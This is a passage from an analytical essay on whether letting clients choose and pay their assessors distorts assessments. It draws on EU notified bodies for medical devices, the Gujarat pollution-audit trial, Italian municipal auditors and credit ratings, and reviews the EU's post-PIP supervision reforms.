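Two details in TÜV Austria's defence were less reassuring. Its expert had described the 14 objections as mostly errors of form, which a dishonest applicant with a real factory could correct by writing better documents. The expert had also said on film that only one of 250 product files hadn't "managed" to pass. TÜV Austria explained that manufacturers correct the flaws it finds until they pass, and that the one failure was a manufacturer that gave up. The near-perfect pass rate doesn't show whether these corrections improve the devices, which could make the system a good one, or only the files, which would make it a bad one.

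BSI also complained about its competitors, saying it had learned of "variable application of the requirements by a few Notified Bodies" from manufacturers that had switched to it from other notified bodies. BSI had an interest in criticising its rivals, but it also dealt with their former clients and presumably saw some of the rivals' work. Variation between notified bodies gives manufacturers a reason to look for a lenient one, but it doesn't show that they did, and the manufacturers BSI described had moved to a body that considered itself stricter.

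A better test uses devices that notified bodies actually approved. The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, reassessed the technical documentation of nine mesh implants that Dutch doctors used in 2018 to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the womb or bladder slip out of place. It found shortcomings in all nine files and concluded that the manufacturers had not properly substantiated the products' safety and performance. This comes close to rechecking the notified bodies' original assessments.

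Meshes with weak files were not necessarily bad. In laboratory tests, six mesh implants from different manufacturers matched their technical documentation in composition and structure, and showed no sign of being unsafe for patients. Five of the six caused no reaction in laboratory-grown cells. Such tests cannot show how a mesh behaves after years in the body, which is one reason the clinical evidence in the file matters.

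All nine files had shortcomings, which suggests that the assessments had a common problem, such as low evidence requirements or a shared idea of what was good enough. If the main problem were manufacturers shopping for lenient notified bodies, at least a few manufacturers would probably have gone to strict ones and had sound files. Client payment could still be the underlying cause if competition had lowered standards at every notified body. Nine products are too few to settle the question, and RIVM may also have read the files more strictly than the rules then required.

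### Comparing Europe with the United States

Manufacturers can choose their notified body in the EU but not their FDA reviewer in the US, so comparing the two systems could in principle show the effect of that choice. In a 2011 debate in the US Congress, some speakers called the European system slick and efficient and others called it opaque and patchy, according to *Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012). The research available at the time couldn't show who was right.

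Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, searched systematically for empirical studies of how the US and EU approve devices and monitor them afterwards. They selected 20 studies and reports from 6,485 initial search results, other searches and experts' suggestions. All but one covered the FDA, alone or alongside the EU. They found almost no rigorous data on European regulation, mainly because notified bodies generally did not release the evidence behind their decisions. In one of the studies, researchers asked the makers of 192 devices subject to British safety alerts for details such as the approving body and the clinical data, and four provided the information.

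The few direct comparisons in the review mostly concern speed. The consultant Ralph Jugo examined 42 applications for FDA premarket approval. Twenty-three of the devices were approved in both the US and the EU, and all of them were approved first in the EU, on average three and a half years earlier. Another analysis, by the Boston Consulting Group and a Californian health-industry institute, found a gap of about three years for devices that needed premarket approval. For those that needed only a 510(k), the gap averaged about four months, and by 2010 it had shrunk to 18 days.

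The choice of assessor does not easily explain this pattern. European manufacturers chose and paid their notified bodies for both sorts of device, yet the EU was much faster only where the FDA demanded far more clinical evidence. Differences in the evidence required are the simpler explanation. The figures can only guide further investigation, because they come from a sample of 12 companies, the analysis was not peer-reviewed, and a fast approval is not necessarily lenient.

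Jugo also found that five of the seven FDA-rejected devices in his sample had obtained approval in the EU. French, German and British regulators had reported no safety problems with those five, and Jugo concluded that the EU's lower burden of proof had not put patients at risk. His sample was tiny, and safety reports would not have revealed devices that were harmless but useless. The FDA's reasons for rejecting the seven included missing clinical data and a failure to demonstrate any clinical benefit, as well as safety concerns.

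Recall figures are not much better. A report funded by the American device industry's trade association estimated 105 high-risk recalls in the EU between 2005 and 2009, close to the 113 and 118 that two American studies counted for the same years. Because the EU had no central reporting system, the estimate is the number of notices from five member states multiplied by 1.66 to cover the rest. Kramer and colleagues point out that the EU had approved more devices, so its rate of recalls per device would be lower. That could mean European devices were safer, or that European regulators found fewer of the dangerous ones.

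Even central reporting can miss a serious fault. The FDA had received 679 reports about the Sprint Fidelis, a wire connecting an implanted defibrillator to the heart, without identifying a specific problem. The manufacturer, Medtronic, recalled it in 2007, three years after approval and three months after doctors published a series of cases. The FDA's evidence standards were also lower than its reputation suggests. Of 123 clinical studies behind the heart and blood-vessel devices it approved by its strictest route from 2000 to 2007, only 27% were randomised.

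In a larger comparison published in the BMJ in 2016, Hwang and colleagues found more safety alerts and recalls among devices approved first in the EU than among those approved first in the United States. This is more direct evidence of a difference in outcomes than anything in the 2012 review. But it cannot isolate the effect of letting manufacturers choose and pay their assessors, because devices approved first in the EU also faced lower evidence requirements there. European patients may also have encountered early faults that manufacturers fixed before US approval.

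Journalists have gathered more cases of harm. *Scandale des implants* (Wery, 2018) describes the Implant Files, an investigation that 250 reporters from 59 media organisations published in late 2018, which raised concerns about the safety of breast and heart implants and of artificial knees and hips. Cases like these show that dangerous implants reached patients, but they can't show whether a notified body chosen by somebody else would have stopped them, since every manufacturer in the EU chose its own. Isolating the effect of choice requires a market in which, under the same rules, some clients pick their auditor and others have one assigned. Economists have run that experiment outside medicine.

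## Is there causal evidence that choosing and paying the auditor distorts reports?

The strongest evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and smoke, and sent a report to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

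The system had safeguards against conflicts of interest. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports risked losing their certification. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audits were unreliable (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

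### A trial with 473 factories

Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

In the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges back-checked 20% of the auditors' readings by arriving unannounced and measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

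Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same visits to a sample of plants that still hired their own auditors. Nobody warned the auditors, and the researchers did not pass the results to the regulator. For both groups of plants, the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with an independent team's measurements from nearly the same time.

For particles in boiler smoke, auditors hired by the plants put 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, and only 7% above it. The back-checks found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. The back-checks would have found the same cluster just below the limit if it had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning up only as far as the law demands, or a regulator friendly to industry setting the limit where most plants already were. Some plants were also much cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that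 auditors were writing down a number under the limit without measuring anything.

The pattern held across the eight air and water pollutants that the researchers analysed.

| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| False reports of compliance (the difference) | 29 points | 5 points |
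| Share of violations that auditors reported | about 35% | about 86% |

The last row assumes that every violation the auditors reported was real. On that assumption, auditors under the old system reported about one in three of the plants that broke the limit. The new system did not end false reporting. Auditors still put 39% of the smoke readings in the band just under the limit, while the back-checks found 14% there.

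*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a Harvard Business School summary for managers who rely on audits of their suppliers' factories, understates the difference. It gives the figure as 80% more false reports when the factory selected and paid the auditor, but the new system cut false reports by about 80%, so they were more than five times as common under the old one.

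In the second year, 15 of the 34 active audit firms worked in both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could test whether the new system produced better reports only because it attracted better auditors. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned it to the plant than when the plant had hired it. Each firm had the same managers and certificates in both systems, so the difference in incentives is the most likely explanation.

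About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit report, and under the old system the most polluting plants seem to have been the most likely not to file. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for this, their estimate of the fall in false reports shrank from 23 percentage points to 19, which is still large.

### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

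Average pollution fell while compliance barely changed because of how the regulator punished violations. When its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the Board threatened it with closure or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in fewer than 10% of cases. So an honest report put only the worst polluters at serious risk of punishment, and they were the ones that cleaned up. The estimated fall in pollution depends on a few extremely dirty plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues defend the uncapped figure because those plants had long records of violations.

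The researchers estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on several strong assumptions.

### Which part of the package worked?

The trial simultaneously changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much the auditor earned and whether anyone checked the work, and its sample was too small to test these changes separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, they could look for a friendly one even if payment were central, and auditors would have a reason to be known as lenient even with back-checks. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher fees or return them to the plant as a discount.

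Two less rigorous comparisons give some idea of which changes mattered. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, against a falling trend. Random assignment, central payment and back-checks had been in place for a year by then, so they had probably not removed all the under-reporting. However, accuracy pay began at all of these plants at once, so something else that changed at the start of that year could be responsible for the jump.

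The other comparison uses the colleges' late visits to plants under the old system, in which plants still chose and paid their auditors. Soon after one of an auditor's clients was back-checked, that auditor's reports on other plants in the old system became more accurate. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that the prospect of a check improves reports even when nothing else changes.

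The Indian policy blogger gulzar05 (2015) reasonably objects that the old Gujarat system was a "very bad, even disingenuous, baseline", because nobody should be surprised that auditors picked and paid by polluters do worse than independent ones. The blogger adds that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. The trial still shows that the old system distorted reports, but the 80% figure would not necessarily hold in a market where assessors usually do the work and charge enough to cover it, because there is less false reporting to remove.

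### Changing only who chooses: Italian town halls

Italy later changed how auditors were selected but kept the rules on their pay. Every Italian municipality must have professional accountants audit its budget. Until the reform, the town council, where the mayor always has a majority, appointed them for three years and could renew the appointment once. Municipalities can't default, so the national government bears the cost if an auditor overlooks bad finances. In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the government ordered that auditors be drawn at random instead.

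Each town switched when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015, so earlier appointments had already fixed the date. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) uses this timing to compare towns that switched early with towns that had yet to switch, in a sample of 5,603 municipalities. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited, 57% were serving a second term and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, each figure was about 1% or lower.

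With a randomly drawn auditor, towns raised their net budget surplus by 8% and their debt repayments by 9% without cutting spending. Their revenue from the local property tax rose by more than 20% because they taxed more property, not because they raised rates. Vannutelli argues that mayors had tolerated tax evasion for political reasons until a stricter auditor made that harder.

The reform is an imperfect test of selection, because the draw also ended reappointment and brought in almost 14,000 new auditors, about 60% of the pool. Vannutelli tried to separate these effects. In small towns, most of the improvement came where the draw produced a newcomer. In larger towns, where the law required auditors with municipal experience, the improvement was still sizeable, so new auditors can't be the whole explanation. The effect was also stronger where the last auditor under the old rules had been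 in a first term, and so could still be reappointed, than where the auditor had been in a second and final term. This is what we would expect if the prospect of reappointment had been making auditors lenient.

Vannutelli measured budgets, not the accuracy of audit reports, so the study shows distortion only indirectly. Municipal auditors also advise the towns they check, and a more independent auditor may have improved the finances by giving better advice. In a later summary, Vannutelli reports that the benefits rose with the auditor's expertise, which suggests a trade-off between independence and expertise. Italy had more than 150,000 registered accountants who could serve as auditors. In a field with few experts, it would be much harder to choose auditors at random and still get competent ones.

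The towns fought the reform for years, and in December 2019 the larger ones won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

### Changing who pays: bond ratings

Credit rating agencies used to charge investors for ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while it still charged investors. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose, which closed the gap.

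S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where it had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer, so it is hard to attribute the change to a general shift in S&P's methods. Duflo and colleagues cite a modern comparison with a similar result. The gap between an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies was wider when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

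A higher rating is not necessarily a less accurate one, though. S&P's ratings rose to match those of Moody's, which issuers were already paying, so the comparison can't show whether S&P had been too harsh before 1974 or became too generous afterwards. Other research on the same change supports the first explanation. An agency under contract to an issuer may get private information that an outsider would not, and agencies that switched to issuer payment began to predict default more accurately and promptly relative to agencies that investors paid. If so, being paid by issuers gave agencies better information as well as a reason to favor those issuers.

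Investors who pay for ratings can also distort them. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants acting as raters skewed their ratings according to the position their investor client held in the rated company. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to scrutinise the rating. The participants had no reputation or career to protect, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the bias is in practice, but it does show that having buyers pay instead of sellers would not remove every conflict of interest.

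### Competition for customers

Car emissions tests are a good setting for studying assessor shopping, because the car's owner picks the testing station, wants a pass and cares little about the pollution. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

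The theory of repeat business requires that stations lose customers they fail, and drivers' behaviour shows that they do. The link with competition is less certain, because nobody assigned stations to crowded or quiet areas at random, and drivers in the two kinds of area may own different cars. The setting is also unusual because rules restricted price competition. Bennett and colleagues argue that stations which can't compete freely on price compete on leniency instead. In Gujarat, where prices were unrestricted, auditors competed on both price and leniency, since the cheapest audit was one with invented readings.

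The evidence from credit ratings is more disputed. Fitch, long a distant third behind Moody's and S&P, grew from under a tenth of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007, with much faster growth in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that where Fitch gained more ground, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high.

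Accounting figures predicted default as well in the industries where Fitch gained most as in others, so Becker and Milbourn doubt that defaults there were harder to predict. Assessor shopping in the strict sense can't explain much either, since Moody's and S&P also rated more than 99.95% of the bonds that Fitch rated. A more likely explanation, from Strausz's model, is that competition leaves each agency with less future profit to protect.

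But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. Evidence on government bonds is mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share and lower ones after the smaller agency DBRS did. Tighter regulation also weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings for market share. Overall, the evidence that competition corrupts ratings is weaker than the evidence that the client's identity matters.

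In separate work on the Gujarat audit market, Duflo and colleagues found some sign that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, so competition can reward honesty. Some plants were apparently willing to pay for a credible report, but far too few to keep reports honest across the market.

### Selection, payment and checking

These studies are good evidence that letting clients choose their assessors distorts assessments. The Italian reform changed how auditors were chosen but not the rules on their pay, and results improved most where auditors had most reason to please the mayor. The emissions tests add direct evidence that clients leave an assessor after failing its test. Neither study measured how many false reports the client's choice of assessor caused, so the size of the effect is unknown.

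The case against client payment on its own is weaker. S&P's switch is the clearest example, but it leaves open whether ratings got worse or merely higher. Payment also seems unlikely to do much damage once the client can no longer choose the assessor, provided the fee is fixed in advance and covers the work. The client could still offer a bribe, but the assessor would no longer depend on that client for future business. Duflo and colleagues also added back-checks and accuracy pay, which address the low effort that a fixed fee allows.

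Changing selection and payment together, with those additions, had a large effect in Gujarat, and this is the firmest of these results because the trial was randomized. But auditors there measured quantities that another team could measure again ten days later. Vannutelli points out that such reports are easier to back-check than an auditor's judgement of a town's finances. A notified body's judgement of clinical evidence is also hard to reduce to a number, so a back-check may produce only a second opinion.

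Gujarat's government adopted only part of what the researchers had tested. The Board approved the reforms in 2012, but needed the High Court's consent and did not introduce them until January 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants have paid a fixed price. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funded the trial, the Board's officials were still reading the audit reports themselves in 2019 and had not begun to recheck readings on site. A former official told 3ie that the Board had adopted only the practical suggestions and kept the rest for later. The pollution boards of two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but adopted neither.

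India has since written random assignment into its national Environment Audit Rules, which the environment ministry issued in August 2025 and which also create a profession of registered environmental auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear lines of authority and limited transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

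Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives accuracy figures for Gujarat's statewide scheme. The 80% fall in false reports came from a package that included back-checks and, by the time the researchers measured it, pay for accuracy. None of these studies tested the combination Gujarat put into practice, which was random assignment and central payment without back-checks or pay for accuracy.

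## What did stricter supervision of notified bodies change?

After the PIP scandal, the EU still let manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, but it supervised those bodies more closely through a Commission regulation in 2013 and the Medical Device Regulation in 2017.

### Joint inspections from 2013

Each member state designates and supervises the notified bodies on its own territory, but their certificates are valid throughout the EU, so one lax authority can put patients in every member state at risk. In 2012, manufacturers and national authorities told the Commission that notified bodies differed widely in how thoroughly they examined clinical evidence and in whether they made unannounced inspections. The notified bodies acknowledged the inconsistencies, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of its device rules.

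The European Commission wrote in the preamble to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (2013) that notified bodies were applying "different degrees of stringency". It attributed this to technical progress, which had made devices too complex for some bodies to assess competently. It did not mention that bodies compete for clients who might prefer a lenient assessor. Most of the 2013 rules therefore dealt with checking the bodies' competence.

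An organisation that wanted to become a notified body now had to admit inspectors from two other member states and the Commission, alongside those from its own country. The visiting inspectors had 45 days to report any failings and recommend whether to designate the organisation. Every other member state could then read the documents and ask questions. The home authority still made the decision, but if it rejected a recommendation from another country, it had to explain why within two weeks. Designations lasted at most five years. Bodies with older, open-ended designations had to go through the new procedure within three years.

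After designation, the home authority had to check bodies with more than 100 clients at least every 12 months and the others at least every 18. Its staff visited the body's offices, reread some of its files and watched its auditors at work in a client's factory. They also had to make unannounced or short-notice visits when needed to verify compliance. These visits were to the notified bodies, so they did not stop a manufacturer from hiding its gel before an announced audit.

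Rereading files is a form of back-check, but the regulation required only "an appropriate number" of them, so each country decided how many. The Commission could investigate a notified body it doubted, but it could only ask the member state to act.

### Rules against shopping and consulting

Four years later, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) kept the joint inspections and added rules on how a notified body deals with its clients. A manufacturer can no longer apply to several bodies at once, and it must now tell a new body about any earlier refusal.

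In the earlier example of shopping, the most lenient of the three assessors caught the defect half the time, and a manufacturer that could hide refusals had a 72% chance of approval. Now suppose that the manufacturer can't hide refusals. If it starts with the most lenient assessor, and each of the others, warned by the refusal, catches the defect with a probability of 0.9, the chance of a false pass falls to about 60%. Even if the warning made the others certain to catch the defect, the chance would still be 50%, because the most lenient assessor misses the defect half the time and disclosure has no effect until an assessor has refused.

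The ban on notified bodies advertising an easy assessment is aimed at that first choice, but manufacturers and their consultants can still compare experiences.

Manufacturers can easily avoid rules on refusals if they can get an informal verdict first. In the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and answers* (2025), national regulators try to prevent this. Before an application, a notified body may check that the product is a medical device and that the manufacturer has classified it correctly. It may not review clinical data, look for gaps in the file or comment on a mock-up. Once the manufacturer has applied, everything the body does counts as part of the assessment. If the manufacturer then withdraws, the body must tell the other notified bodies, so withdrawing just before a refusal still leaves a record.

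The record depends on a database called Eudamed. Notified bodies could use its section on certificates from 2021, but they were not required to until May 2026. Before that, warnings about earlier refusals relied on voluntary entries and any other channels the bodies used.

The Coordination Group also distinguishes permitted guidance from banned consultancy. A notified body may tell a manufacturer what the law requires, but not how to meet the requirement. It may not run a manufacturer's internal audits or privately train the manufacturer's staff, though it may hold courses open to the public. Notified bodies may discuss procedures and missing data with applicants, but cannot charge extra for these conversations. These limits are meant to keep advice from becoming a second source of income, as it was for Arthur Andersen.

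Several rules concern individual assessors. The Coordination Group interprets the ban on tying pay to results broadly, so even a bonus for meeting general targets can be a problem if it is indirectly linked to how many assessments end in approval. Inspectors should therefore read a sample of contracts, including that of the head of certification. Whoever makes the final decision on a certificate must not have worked on the assessment. But that person still works for the notified body, which loses the client if it refuses the certificate.

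The rules on former employees show how hard it is to achieve independence in a specialised field. Assessors need relevant experience, such as two years designing, making, testing or using the kind of device they assess, so notified bodies mostly hire people from industry. New assessors may not judge a former employer for three years, and may never judge a device they helped to design or make. The 2017 regulation is looser on consultants than the 2013 one because it dropped their fixed waiting period. The Coordination Group expects notified bodies to keep similar safeguards, but its guidance isn't binding.

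The 2017 regulation also addresses the weaknesses that PIP exploited. Notified bodies must audit factories without notice, check that finished devices match their technical documentation, and examine how the manufacturer controls its purchasing. An auditor who followed these rules at PIP in 2004 would have had a good chance of finding the fraud, regardless of who had chosen the auditor.

### A second opinion on high-risk devices

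Before a notified body can certify some high-risk devices, mainly class III implants, it must send its report on the clinical evidence, with the manufacturer's clinical documents, to the Commission, which forwards them to a panel of independent experts. The panel first decides whether the case needs an opinion, for example because the device is novel and could have a major effect on patients. If it does, the panel judges whether the evidence is good enough. By 2025 there were 12 such panels for medical devices and one for diagnostic tests, with the European Medicines Agency as their secretariat.

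The notified body isn't bound by the opinion, but must publicly justify any decision not to follow it. If the panel finds the evidence insufficient, the notified body can approve the device for a narrower use, shorten the certificate's validity or require more studies after the device goes on sale.

Panel review is the closest the EU comes to a routine back-check of clinical judgement, and it happens before patients receive the device. The panel's members also don't depend on the manufacturer for business. But they review only documents, so a panel would have approved PIP's file, which described an acceptable gel. Manufacturers can also avoid the panel by presenting a device as a modified version of one they already sell for the same purpose, if the notified body accepts that the changes do not worsen the balance of benefits and risks. The notified body, whose work the panel would check,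 therefore decides whether the exemption applies.

Notified bodies can attach conditions to other certificates too, such as dates for reviewing new clinical data or a term shorter than the usual maximum of five years. This makes the published totals harder to interpret, because a conditional certificate can come from a strict assessor with doubts or from a lenient one keeping a client whose evidence should have led to a refusal. In 2025 the Coordination Group was working on guidance about when such certificates are appropriate.

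### What the results show

The European Commission judges that the 51 notified bodies now have a capacity comparable to that under the old rules. Another 12 applications for designation were pending in October 2025.

Notified bodies had refused only 650 applications, or 2.3%, by February 2025, and about two-thirds of refusals had administrative causes. If that proportion applies to all 650, at most about 230 refusals, or 0.8% of applications, could have been about the quality of the device or its evidence. More than 15,000 applications had led to neither a certificate nor a refusal, because manufacturers had withdrawn them or were still waiting, although the counts are not exactly comparable.

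If the system removes bad devices, it must do so mostly through corrections, withdrawals and decisions not to apply, because the refusal rate is under 1%. The low rate alone is not evidence of leniency, because manufacturers can correct faults during the assessment and the stricter rules may have discouraged weak applications.

In its evaluation of the 2017 rules, the Commission found that they had strengthened the requirements for clinical evidence and for supervising notified bodies, but that supervision was still uneven between countries. Notified bodies had not become as consistent as intended, partly because they interpreted the requirements differently and partly because national authorities lacked the capacity to oversee them. The Commission could not estimate what would have happened without the reform, because the earlier data were too poor.

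The Commission notes that no major safety scandal has occurred since the rules took effect. This is encouraging but weak evidence. PIP's fraud lasted for more than seven years before inspectors found it, and the Medical Device Regulation has applied for only five and a half. Many devices on sale also still rely on pre-reform certificates. Manufacturers have until the end of 2027 to replace these for high-risk devices, and until the end of 2028 for medium-risk ones.

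Manufacturers and notified bodies now have fewer formal disputes about a device's risk class. National authorities reported 167 decisions on such disputes under the old rules between 2014 and 2021, and 23 under the Medical Device Regulation. The Commission warns against attributing the fall to clearer law. A manufacturer that has waited a long time for a place with a notified body may also be reluctant to challenge it.

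Surveys are weak evidence of public confidence. Fewer than 20% of those who answered the Commission's public consultation thought the new rules contributed significantly to trust in the system. In a separate survey, 71% of consultants and notified bodies thought trust had increased, compared with 46% of companies and trade associations. The Commission points out that people with complaints are more likely to answer a consultation. Notified bodies, for their part, have an interest in believing that people trust them.

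### The cost of stricter assessment

The reform started with too few assessors. An organisation could not accept applications under the new rules until it had completed the new designation procedure, and few had done so when the rules took effect. The COVID-19 pandemic had meanwhile made on-site audits difficult. The shortage of assessors put hospitals at risk of running short of devices, so the EU repeatedly extended the life of old certificates, which delayed the checks that the reform was meant to bring.

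Shortages and withdrawals of critical devices emerged once the new rules applied, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report on the current reform. Devices for rare conditions were especially vulnerable, because manufacturers have to recover the cost of gathering evidence from few patients. Around 90% of European medical technology companies are small or medium-sized, and most of those have fewer than 50 employees.

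MedTech Denmark, a trade association, complains that companies have taken existing products off the European market and often launch new ones in the United States or Asia first. Previously, European patients often got new devices years before Americans did. The association's members would benefit from lighter rules, but the Commission and the member states accept the general complaint.

It is harder to tell how much patients have lost. A manufacturer may drop a device because it has no good evidence that the device works, in which case the rules have worked as intended. It may also drop a useful device because a proper study would cost more than the device would earn in sales. Neither case appears in the refusal figures, since the manufacturer never applies. Counting withdrawn products therefore can't show whether the reform has mostly prevented false passes or mostly caused losses that resemble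 false refusals.

Companies also still complain that notified bodies reach different conclusions from the same rules. The Coordination Group has endorsed more than 100 guidance documents, but only about 40% of respondents to the public consultation thought its guidance made the law clearer. National authorities have a joint procedure for deciding whether a borderline product counts as a medical device and which class it belongs to, but it takes 347 days on average and its results aren't binding.

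Manufacturers usually describe this inconsistency as a burden, because they can't predict what an assessor will ask for. It also gives them a reason to shop around, since they would gain nothing by looking for a lenient notified body if every body applied the same standard. Making the bodies more consistent would therefore help honest manufacturers and make it harder for others to shop for leniency, without changing who chooses or pays the assessor.

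### Did the incentive change?

Stricter supervision mainly made it more likely that a lenient decision would be noticed, and gave the notified body more to lose if it was. National authorities reread some files, foreign inspectors take part in reassessments, and a body that does poor work can lose its designation. The reforms mostly left the commercial pressure to be lenient in place, because a body that refuses a manufacturer still risks losing the client.

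Stricter supervision could be enough to keep assessors honest if the expected loss from being caught now exceeds the fees they would lose by refusing a client. That expected loss has almost certainly risen since 2012, but nobody has shown that it exceeds the fees. Whether it does probably varies between a large body with hundreds of clients and a small one that depends on a few.

The pollution audits in Gujarat give some reason for doubt. False reports were common under the old system there, even though it had safeguards such as a three-year limit on auditing the same plant. The European rules are weaker on rotation, since they require notified bodies to rotate the members of an assessment team but let a manufacturer keep the same body indefinitely. However, European authorities re-examine some of the work, which nobody did routinely in Gujarat before the trial.

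The shortage of notified bodies may have reduced their incentive to be lenient more than any rule meant to do so, because a body with a long queue of applicants can refuse one and quickly replace the lost income. This effect will fade if capacity grows, and 12 new bodies would increase the present number by almost a quarter. Shorter queues would help patients waiting for devices, but they would also make each client more valuable to its assessor.

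The best evidence would be how often the authorities disagreed with each notified body after rereading its files. If they published those rates, outsiders could compare strict and lenient bodies in a way that refusal rates don't allow. Choosing the files at random would make the comparison much more reliable, because an authority that checks only where it suspects problems will find more of them.

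### The current reform

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed another reform, this time mainly to make the rules simpler and cheaper to follow. Manufacturers would still choose and pay their notified bodies. The Commission did not do an impact assessment, arguing that the key features of the system would stay the same.

Supervision would become more centralised. Experts from the Commission and other member states, who already help to designate and reassess notified bodies, would also help to monitor them regularly. The notified bodies' coordination group would report directly to the national regulators' Coordination Group. The expert panels would include more kinds of experts and would also advise manufacturers in some cases.

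Assessments would become lighter for many products. Notified bodies would do less work on lower-risk devices and have more freedom over how often to audit, and manufacturers of "well-established" devices would face fewer requirements. The proposal would also end fixed five-year recertification, a change MedTech Denmark supports. According to Trevino in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, most commentary on the package has covered it. Ending recertification would remove one source of repeat fees, so a notified body would lose slightly less by being strict. The larger effect is probably that it would also remove a fixed occasion for examining the device again.

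Payment would change a little. According to the European Parliament, the Commission could set fees for certain activities, including the assessment and monitoring of notified bodies. It could also set the level and structure of the fees that notified bodies charge, with lower fees for very small and small manufacturers. Several member states object that this could threaten the finances of smaller notified bodies. This could also affect safety, because an assessor with little profit to protect has less to lose from a scandal. But fees fixed by a public authority would stop manufacturers from bargaining over price, which in Gujarat had driven fees below the cost of a proper audit.

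The proposal also includes a procedure for settling disputes between manufacturers and notified bodies, which some governments consider difficult in its current form. Manufacturers would probably use any such procedure mostly to challenge strict decisions, since nobody involved in a lenient decision has a reason to complain. It could correct some false refusals, but it would push notified bodies only toward leniency.

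TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warns in its press release *Medizinprodukte* that fewer independent checks would create gaps in safety. It would prefer to reward manufacturers that have a proven record of quality with less testing and lower costs. Its members earn money from these checks, so it has an interest in keeping them, but its proposal would also give manufacturers a reason to care about more than the certificate. For that to work, someone other than the manufacturer's own assessor would have to verify the record. Notified bodies would also need better information about how devices perform after sale, and RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that a trade group has asked for access to Eudamed for this purpose.

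The member states agreed on a joint position on 8 December 2026, according to the TÜV-Verband. In June, several of them had doubted whether joint monitoring would be worth its cost and worried about the combined effect of so many simplifications. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament moved its vote forward from early 2027 to December 2026. Parliament and the member states must then agree on a common text before any of these changes can become law.

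## What happened when the FDA let private reviewers examine devices?

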